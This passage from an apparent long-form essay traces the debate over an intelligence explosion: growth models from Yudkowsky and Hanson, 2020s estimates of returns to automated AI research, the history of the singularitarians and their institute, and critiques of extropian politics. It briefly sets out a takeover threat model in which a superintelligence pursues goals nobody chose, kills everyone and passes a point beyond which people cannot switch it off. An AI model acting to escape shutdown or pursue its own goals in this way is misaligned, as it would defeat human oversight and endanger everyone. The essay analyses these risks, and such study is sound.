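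He fell back on an argument from positive feedback. Once technology can improve intelligence, he said, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and anyone who works with positive feedback knows that it speeds things up and pushes them to "unreasonable" extremes.

An explosion requires positive feedback, but the feedback must also be strong enough, and Yudkowsky's reply gave no measure of its strength. A savings account has positive feedback, because interest earns more interest, yet at a fixed rate each doubling takes as long as the last. Every row of the table above also has positive feedback, including the one where h is 3 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky did forecast how soon the singularity might come. With computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme, he thought he could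 have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

### The figures Hanson asked for

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before, which makes h about 1.15.

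Economists usually treat this as evidence against runaway growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the work to show that steady progress takes an ever-increasing research effort. That is true as long as people do the research, because faster chips do not produce more engineers. With a fixed staff, progress slows whenever h is above 1. But in Yudkowsky's scenario each doubling of computing speed also doubles the research effort, so progress slows only if h is above 2. An h of 1.15 is far below that and lengthens his four years only to about 4.7.

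Hanson was also right that twice as many engineers would not halve the doubling time, since they would get in each other's way and duplicate some of the work. This lengthens the series but does not change the threshold, because Bloom's engineers had the same problem and the figure of 18 already reflects it.

The data therefore answer only one of Hanson's objections. Chip research did not get harder fast enough to stop a loop of this kind, but the loop exists only if faster computers lead to more research. Ten years after the exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary computers do not meet this condition. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he imagined giving Intel's engineers much faster or much slower computers. He expected "not all that much" to happen, with a doubling time of perhaps 17 or 19 months instead of 18. The engineers used computers all day, but a lack of computing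 power was not holding them back.

### Hanson's two-speed economy

Hanson built a model of explosive growth a few months before the 1998 debate. Its equations show why he expected the world economy to take another century and a half to reach the fast mode, and why he doubted that any one invention could get it there sooner.

In the model, growth depends on how much of the world's capital goes into making more capital. Capital includes skills as well as machines. Let s be that share, divided by the fraction of an investment's return that the investor gets to keep. (The rest goes to other people, such as rivals who copy the idea.) For people with an ordinary dislike of risk, Hanson's equations combine to give

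g = (s × d − n) / (1 − s)

where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, d is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 per cent a year, and n is population growth, which was then 1.4 per cent. For 1995 Hanson estimated s at 68 per cent, which gives growth of 2 per cent a year, about the true figure. At 90 per cent, growth would be 13 per cent a year. As s approaches 100 per cent, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and growth becomes enormous. The sceptic's model has a singularity in it too.

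Hanson dated it by extending a trend. He put s at 13 per cent in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905. If the trend continues in a straight line, s reaches 100 per cent near 2150. This is a weak basis for a date, since there are only four points and the one for 1750 is based on two countries. He called the result possible, "though not obvious".

His reasons for doubting a quicker route are better than the date he gives. Investors compete to be first, so they start a project as soon as it promises an ordinary return and lose the extra profit they could have made by waiting. A technology that makes a few projects extremely productive therefore does little for growth. To raise growth much, it has to improve the worst project that anyone still thinks worth doing, which means improving almost everything. Bottlenecks make this harder. If power stations could produce electricity for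 free, for example, most of the bill would remain, because customers pay mainly for delivery.

But a machine that could do any human job might be the exception. By Hanson's figures, human skills earn about two-thirds of all income, so a cheap substitute for them would improve nearly every project at once. Hanson later came to think so himself, and in a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, he suggested that such machines could make the world economy double in weeks rather than years.

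### Acceleration without a break

Kurzweil accepted that technological progress feeds on itself, but he rejected the idea that its growth would become infinite. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that each generation of technology helps create the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He traced computing through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and found that its price had fallen at an increasing rate since 1900.

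In the terms used above, this growth is faster than p = 1 but slower than any larger p. The philosopher Ord (2026) writes it as dI/dt = k I log I in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the number of doublings per decade rises from one to two, then four, then eight, computers become about 33,000 times as powerful over those four decades. But the curve never goes vertical. Kurzweil preferred it for that reason, as he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

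The law describes the past better than it explains it. Vacuum tubes replaced relays in time to continue the trend, but this does not guarantee that something will replace silicon in time.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion about infinity with a stronger argument. Each round of the feedback loop takes time, because a person or machine has to design the next system, build or train it, and put it to work. Ord calls this the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

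If making a batch of chips takes three months however clever the designers are, Yudkowsky's first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later doubling also takes 3 months. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but it reaches 32 times the original after four years and then rises sixteenfold every year.

Ord therefore expects any real explosion to have three phases. Growth speeds up while machines replace people in the self-improvement loop, becomes a very fast exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and levels off as it approaches some limit. If so, Kurzweil was right about the mathematics, but Yudkowsky could still be right about what it would be like to live through, because the discontinuity thesis requires a sudden change of pace and doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite.

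### From the 2008 debate to cognitive reinvestment

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again online. By then Yudkowsky had largely stopped basing his argument on hardware and based it instead on a program that rewrites itself, so that each gain in ability makes it better at finding the next one. He thought a single project might build such a program, which could then outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or even hours.

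Hanson allowed that growth could become very fast, but denied that it would happen in one place. He thought progress comes from many small innovations across the whole economy, which firms buy, copy and adapt from each other. A lone machine would have to improve faster by itself than everyone else put together, and he saw no precedent for that.

Part of Yudkowsky's case was that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out or explode. Gentle growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. This is true in the long run, since only an h of exactly 2 gives steady growth forever. In the first few years, however, a wider range of values gives nearly steady growth. If h is 1.9, each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, and if h is 2.1, it takes 5 per cent more. The first three doublings take 5.7 years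 in one case and 6.3 in the other, so either would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth. The difference would be clear after twenty years, when a doubling would take about one year if h is 1.9 and about three if it is 2.1.

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion, Yudkowsky's original series in which faster machines design faster machines, from an intelligence explosion, Good's process in which cleverer machines design cleverer ones. He argued that Good's process can continue only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that an opponent's most promising reply was probably to deny this proportionality.

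There is no agreed meaning of "proportionate" here because intelligence has no natural unit. For example, according to a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the quality of the algorithms grew exponentially. If exponential effort produces only steady gains, self-improvement looks unlikely to cause runaway growth. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so Ord points out that one could equally well say the programs' strength grew exponentially.

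Yudkowsky tried to make the question measurable in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a machine gets on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence it gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each splitting atom sets off slightly more than one other on average, and dies away if it sets off slightly fewer. His main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet they produced science and cities, so he concluded that returns had not been falling steeply at that point. This is reasonable evidence about brains, but it gives little idea of how hard an engineer would find the next improvement to a machine. Yudkowsky presented the paper largely as a call for better data.

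### Measuring the returns

Better data began to appear in the 2020s, most of it about software. A company can get more from its AI systems without waiting for new chips, because better algorithms do more with the chips it already owns. Researchers now usually ask whether software improvements alone could produce runaway growth while the number of chips stays fixed.

They measure the returns to research by r, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. The threshold for runaway growth is 1. r is above 1 when h is below 2, and below 1 when h is above 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate r. The simplest, which Bloom used, divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort.

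*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, collects estimates for several fields. The last column gives them converted to the h of Yudkowsky's series.

| Field | r | h |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 to 7 | 1.10 to 1.15 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.5 |
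| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Most of the estimates are slightly above the threshold for explosive growth. The estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant to modern AI, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust upwards for improvements that these studies don't cover, such as entirely new abilities, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses about 1.25 for software in general.

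Eth and Davidson also show that software can improve greatly in the first year even if r is below the threshold. Suppose the first doubling after machines take over AI research takes a month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing in this case, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

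The main weakness of these estimates is that they all come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. AI research requires experiments that run on chips, so if the supply of chips stops growing, a million automated researchers might spend their time waiting for the same machines. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from AI companies. They found that extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power in their basic model, but not in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

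Another problem is that r counts copies. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, but they are no cleverer than before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that numbers cannot replace ability, just as no crowd of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. On this view, a runaway has two conditions. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, must rise fast enough that progress doesn't wait for the humans who do the remaining tasks. Efficiency must also rise fast enough to supply the extra workers, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

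Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must be above 1 for runaway growth, but both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1, and software growth runs away in 49 per cent of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, which existing studies disagree about by a factor of ten. When the simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency gains, runaway growth never occurs in the slowest fifth but occurs in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

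Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback loop was already strong enough in 2026 to sustain itself, with people still doing much of the work. They measure ability with an index of test results from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its models had made them about four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent needed. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

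Even a loop above the threshold might not speed up everything. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts cost the same, making the improvable one free would only halve the total cost, and the acceleration would end there. They also think that AI progress may accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as code and mathematics, while messier subjects lag.

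Their 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out the return passing 15 per cent soon.

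## How did singularitarians go from hastening AI to warning against it?

The singularitarians were the extropians in the greatest hurry to build superhuman AI. Twenty-five years after Yudkowsky wrote their principles, he was arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI. He had stopped believing that a smarter machine would naturally be kinder, but he still believed that it could overtake the world very quickly.

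### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, an extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the singularity. Yudkowsky still used the word in roughly that sense in September 1998, when he counted Moravec and Drexler among the "Strong Singularitarians" in a message that Hanson quoted on the extropians' list. Yudkowsky believed that a machine about five times as intelligent as a human would very quickly reach nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. Hanson asked whether all these people meant the same thing, and why he could find no published analysis supporting the idea.

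Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of thing the singularity was. Hanson wanted to examine it as a concept of Vinge's. Yudkowsky answered that it was "a real event that happens to a civilization", and that Vinge had only noticed it. People could try to hasten the singularity only if it was an event.

Yudkowsky asked Plus if he could have the word "singularitarian", and Plus agreed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he revised until April 2001, defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it, which meant that belief alone was no longer enough. He graded this work at 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them.

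He also excluded people who wanted the singularity only for themselves. Someone who hoped to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind was not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. A singularitarian could even believe the singularity would exterminate humanity, provided she expected to die too.

### One goal and one route

Extropians worked on many projects at once, including cryonics, digital cash and betting markets. Singularitarians put building a superintelligence first because they expected it to finish the rest. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop it, along with poverty, cruelty and every other evil. If the singularity would end death, bringing it forward by a week would save about a million lives, more than any cryonics company could.

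He chose AI as the route partly out of fear. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short war across the whole planet, so somebody would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence first, and only a superintelligence could have a conscience. He compared banning nanotechnology to steering a car by shooting out its tyres and refused to support a ban, so the only option left was to build a superintelligence first.

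Working on AI was also cheaper than trying to improve human brains, and it didn't require getting around drug regulators. In a December 2002 message, which a reader later quoted back to him, Yudkowsky said he would gladly share his ideas for improving human brains if anybody offered at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way around the regulators.

### The seed AI

The singularitarians also believed that a few people could bring about the singularity, because of an idea Yudkowsky called seed AI. Good's argument had started with a machine already more intelligent than any human. A seed AI would start out much weaker, but its programmers would design it to understand and improve its own code. They would write the first version and the program would do most of the remaining work, so a small team would be enough if its members were clever.

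The contents list of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) runs from a "self-optimizing compiler" to "Transcendence". A compiler translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. An optimizing compiler can compile itself to run faster, but the faster version makes the same improvements, so a second round gains nothing. To keep improving, a seed AI would have to get better at finding improvements, and in 2000 nobody had written a program that kept doing that.

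In 1998 Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would take five years' work and then at most another year, so he evidently expected the program to do much of the work itself. Sandberg had argued in the same debate that no group smaller than a nation could keep developing technology alone. Sandberg's argument would not apply to the makers of a seed AI if it could learn every speciality.

### Shock levels

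In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which ranked people by how strange a future they could discuss calmly:

| Level | What a person takes calmly | Who is usually there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present-day technology | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
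| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians |
| 4 | The singularity and the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

According to the advice that came with the scale, a listener can usually cope with ideas one level above her own, but ideas two levels up will frighten her. For example, someone still nervous about virtual reality might listen to a talk about curing ageing, but should not hear about uploading yet.

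This is a sensible guide to conversation, but as a way of ranking people it counts fear as a sign that somebody has not yet caught up. It can't account for someone who understands superintelligence perfectly well and fears it, as Yudkowsky did within a few years.

The SL4 mailing list, named after the top level, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It followed an earlier list for singularitarians. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) had told applicants that he would approve each subscription himself. But he disliked being treated as a leader. When an extropian suggested renaming the believers "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap and said he had no authority over any other singularitarian.

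### The institute

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the extropians' mailing list, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), how open-source AI programs could start a new industry and lead to the singularity. The target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

On 27 July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with initial funding from Atkins. The institute's stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in July 2001 it began developing a programming language called Flare for this purpose. It cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines.

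The founders wanted the singularity to come quickly. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival was to create it as soon as possible, and that if it was delayed, many people then alive would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were still living, and he didn't want them to die.

### Why a smarter machine was supposed to be good

Yudkowsky was sixteen or seventeen when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, and he decided at once to spend his life creating one. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of blog posts about his past mistakes, he recalls being asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. The answer seemed obvious to him. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he reasoned that more intelligence should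 bring more morality.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he later reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth nothing and no choice is better than another, so that case can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it in thousands of years of trying, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them.

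Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 per cent chance that life has a meaning. If it does, building the machine is worth 10 and not building it is worth 4. If it doesn't, both are worth 0. Building then has an expected value of 5, compared with 2 for not building. If the chance of a meaning is only 1 per cent, the values fall to 0.1 and 0.04, but building still has the higher expected value, as it does at any probability above zero.

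The arithmetic is correct, but the zeros are wrong, because people would still mind being killed even if the universe contained no morality that every mind must obey. If the machine kills everyone in that case, and we count that as −100, then building is worth 5 − 50 = −45, given an even chance of each case. Not building is still worth 2. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had confused a reason that would compel any possible mind with what human beings mean by "right".

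He also answered people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right and there was no reason to object. By this argument, no bad result could count against the project.

### Two cracks

The first doubt came from an argument about nanotechnology. In about 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky was debating other enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps with walls of diamond. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. During this argument he first realised that all intelligent life from Earth could die out. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake.

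The discovery changed Yudkowsky's plans very little. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" to get it before nanotechnology, which he had already planned to do for other reasons. Since this new and alarming fact left his plan unchanged, he may not have really considered it, and he later thought so himself.

The second doubt, in 2000, was smaller but weakened his position more. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls wondering whether some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. His own theory implied that killing them would not be wrong in that case. But these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one, and he hated the thought of anyone fighting over the singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was funding the institute and probably wouldn't want to be killed either.

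He treated this as a small flaw in a good theory and set out to fix it with a backup morality, which the AI could use if it found no true one. For the first time, he had to ask how a programmer would write a morality into a machine. He couldn't rely on the AI to find out what was right, because the backup was for the case in which there was nothing to find. Once he had to think about the code, he began to see morality as something a programmer must put into the machine.

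He did not drop the old belief at once. The April 2001 text of the *Principles* still calls it "probably true" that superintelligent means super-ethical, though he no longer assumed that a superintelligence's ethics would look like kindness. He also wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share. His reason was that dying for something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

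### Safety as a reason to hurry

Yudkowsky published his answer to the new problem in June 2001, in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He rejected fixed laws and restraints because a machine that kept getting smarter would eventually get around them.

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Friendship content is getting a particular decision right, friendship acquisition is building a machine that can learn to get decisions right, and friendship structure is building one that wants to learn. He thought other AI researchers would have to solve the first two anyway, but not the third. Suppose a programmer tells a machine that people want to be rich. If the machine treats the sentence as its goal, it will force money on a monk, but if it treats the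 sentence as evidence of what the programmer meant, it can notice that the monk is unhappy and ask. Since programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes, Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would help correct them.

Yudkowsky also wanted engineers to prepare for a harder case than the one they expected. He compared this to building a toll bridge, where the owner should assume half as many drivers as he hopes for, but the engineer should assume ten times as many, mostly in heavy trucks. For AI, that meant planning for a hard takeoff within weeks or hours, with no chance to recover from an error. Yudkowsky also thought this case was the most likely one, and expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent and to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

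In 2001 he saw this as a reason to create a Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all, rather than to slow down. He argued that as computers get faster, building an AI takes less genius, until any good hacker can do it, but making one Friendly takes as much understanding as before. If the world waited, someone would eventually be clever enough to build an AI but not clever enough to make it safe. He opposed both regulating the research and giving it up.

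Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on how hard Friendliness is. He expected it to take at most a tenth as much programmers' time as the rest of the AI. If the rest takes 100 years of programmers' work, a careful team needs 110, and slightly better staff can make up the difference. But if Friendliness adds 200 years of work, the careful team needs 300 and loses to any careless rival of the same size. His low estimate was a prediction of his own untested theory.

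### Bostrom's list

While Yudkowsky was working on the design, Bostrom was describing the danger for a wider audience. His paper *Existential Risks* appeared in a transhumanist journal in 2002, but a draft must have been circulating earlier, because Yudkowsky used it in 2001. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically damage its potential. He listed eleven ways intelligent life could end suddenly, starting with the most probable. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and somebody switching off the simulation we might be living in.

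He also argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody would survive the error to learn from it. This challenged a central part of the extropians' case for progress, since More's advice to try many things at once and copy whatever works is useless if a single failure can kill everybody.

Nanotechnology was at the top of the list, but Yudkowsky believed that a Friendly AI would protect people from nanotechnology better than nanotechnology would protect them from AI, so the list did not by itself favour caution about AI. He also warned against running from one risk into a bigger one. His example was a choice between a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. Frightened people might choose the plan because it offers some hope of complete safety, though its overall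 risk is about 86 per cent.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky fully changed his mind in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. This was embarrassing in a field where people respected programs, or at least a promise to write one once they had funding.

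Until then he had assumed that the future itself was safe. He knew that individuals could die, and later that nanotechnology could kill everybody, but he still felt that a singularity, if people lived to see it, would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now understood, as he put it, that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and ran the best project in the world. The best project could still fail if every project relied on the same mistaken assumption.

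He wrote that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" at that moment. He still believed in a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and defended the idea against Hanson in 2008. When he thought superintelligence would be good, he had welcomed a fast takeoff because it would end death and poverty sooner. After 2002 he saw the speed as the worst part, because it would leave no time to notice and correct a mistake.

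Shane Legg, who read the 2008 post and co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, saw a problem with stopping. He thought that working out Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both were right. If Friendliness takes longer, a careful team cannot protect anyone by winning the race or by dropping out of it.

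This is Yudkowsky's own account of his thinking, written six years or more after some of the events. He distrusted his memory of the 1997 argument and said he found his old writings too painful to reread. Documents from the time support the order of events, but they also show that the institute changed more gradually than Yudkowsky, its founder, says he did.

### A slower change at the institute

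Timelines gives the purposes that the institute declared on its tax forms:

| Years | Declared purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI, and build a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of survival |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

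The institute's aim gradually shifted from building the machine to studying how to make it safe, though even the last version of that aim allowed the institute to build one "as necessary". As late as 2008, the year Yudkowsky described his great stop, the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, was the institute's director of research until 2010.

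The institute also became better known. It moved to California in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to it that winter. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, and the speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky. The institute held a summit every year until 2012. The summits spread the warning about AI, but they also introduced AI builders to investors. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors.

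Meanwhile the word "singularitarian" was going back to its old meaning. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose writer has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views about general AI. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should call themselves "elder singularitarians".

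In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a teaching organization Kurzweil had helped to found. On 30 January 2013 the institute, whose people had redefined the word "singularitarian", dropped "singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That spring it announced it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

### From winning the race to stopping it

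Yudkowsky also changed his mind about bans. In 2000 he wrote that outlawing a technology leaves it to outlaws. *Creating Friendly AI* called giving up AI "implausible to the point of impossibility", arguing that no ban could bind every country and faction. But in a 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he called for a moratorium on training the most powerful systems and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, according to the wiki entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

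In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will pursue goals that nobody chose and kill everyone in the process. Engineers can test such a machine only while it is too weak to take over, so they have to get it right by then, but what worked on the weak version may fail on the strong one.

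This argument requires a point after which people can no longer switch the machine off, but not the hard takeoff envisioned in 2001. It would work just as well if the machine took ten years to become dangerous. A gradual rise would give people more time to prepare, but they would still have only one chance to pass that point safely.

Yudkowsky also remained confident after he turned from hastening AI to warning against it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. His mistake about a friendly singularity in 1997 is a reason to judge his later argument about a deadly one on its merits and to give little weight to how sure he sounds, though it does not make him wrong now.

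### Max More stays the course

Max More came from the same movement but never began warning against AI. In 2023, as calls for a pause grew louder, he responded with a blog essay, *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*. He opposes halting the research and thinks people who expect doom give too little weight to what AI could do for human life, above all in the fight against ageing. His argument applies the Proactionary Principle, which holds that people should consider what they would lose by going without a technology.

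His position is consistent with the surge he predicted in 1998. If he is right that even a superintelligence would mostly have to work at other people's pace, companies and governments will see AI systems fail in small ways first and can correct them by trial and error. Yudkowsky lost his confidence in progress because he did not believe there would be time for such corrections.

The harm from delay that worries More is real and can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. If AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is far more than anybody can promise, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point, even without counting people not yet born.

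So a small reduction in a real risk of extinction would justify waiting a year, and an opponent of delay has to argue either that the risk is tiny or that waiting would not reduce it. The second argument is stronger, because a pause that only careful companies obeyed would let careless ones take the lead and could increase the risk, as Yudkowsky himself argued in 2001.

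## Did they leave out politics?

The extropians had strong political opinions from the start. But they wrote far more about freeing inventors than about the people who might lose by an invention, and critics began to attack them for this in the mid-1990s. The charge that they left out politics contains three claims:

- They ignored who would own the new technology and who would lose by it.
- They treated the state only as an obstacle.
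- By calling the singularity inevitable, believers removed it from public choice.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about ownership. The extropians' view of the state was crude at first, but they had thought about it, and More later softened his view. The claim about inevitability fits Vinge and Kurzweil better than it fits the extropians.

### Who would own the machines?

The best-known attack was *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by Barbrook and Cameron, two researchers at the University of Westminster in London. It argued that Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with the yuppies' love of business. Technological determinism, the belief that a new technology brings about a certain kind of society by itself, held the two together. Someone who believes that computers will make everybody free and rich has little reason to campaign for better schools or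 higher taxes.

Barbrook and Cameron argued that this belief overlooked the low-paid, non-union workers who made the Valley's chips in unhealthy factories, and the people in poor city districts who could not afford the new online services. Barbrook and Cameron saw the "Extropian cult" as the extreme case, a group of privileged people who hoped to gain immortality as well.

The usual answer is that new technologies start out expensive and become cheap, as Sandberg said of mobile phones. This is less comforting when the technology is medical. Suppose a treatment that stops ageing costs $200,000 a year when it first appears and $2,000 a year two decades later. People can wait twenty years for a cheap phone, but someone who needed the treatment in the first ten years and couldn't afford it would have died before the price fell.

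Barbrook and Cameron were less convincing about AI. They thought its enthusiasts wanted obedient slaves and would never get them, because people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. Good had argued that a machine could take over the inventing. If he was right, ownership matters even more. Workers can bargain as long as the owners need them, and the owners of machines that design and repair each other would not need them.

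Some extropian remarks on the subject were chilling. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of his robots. Moravec answered that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Dery objected to comparing extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, but Moravec said he would make the comparison. Goertzel, who retold the exchange in *The Extropian Creed*, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and his remarks alone are poor evidence of what other extropians believed.

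Goertzel's better evidence was how little the extropians wrote about how the poor would benefit. A libertarian can argue that wealth from unregulated technology will trickle down to them. Goertzel thought this was wrong but plausible, but it bothered him that libertarians and extropians gave it so little attention, and he wondered whether they took it seriously. His doubt was reasonable, because anyone who expects the poor to benefit should try early on to work out how much they will get and how soon.

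Goertzel also recalled Chislenko saying, only half joking, that sellers should meter the air and let those who couldn't pay suffocate, though he added that Chislenko was unfailingly generous and gave his own ideas away. More argued seriously that private owners would have a reason to protect the air from polluters. That argument doesn't settle who would own the air to begin with. The air over a town would be private if every resident owned an equal share or if one company owned all of it.

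A few people on the extropians' list did propose answers. In his book *The Spike*, Broderick predicted that automation would put great numbers of people out of work and called for a guaranteed income. He argued that robots are productive because of the work of all earlier generations, so the income would be "an inheritance, something owed to all the children of a society". The World Transhumanist Association conceded in its 1999 list of questions and answers that the rich might buy greater intelligence and use it to get richer, and it recommended taxes and free public services over a ban. Hughes (2002), a left-wing transhumanist, reports both proposals in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* and presents them as departures from the extropian mainstream.

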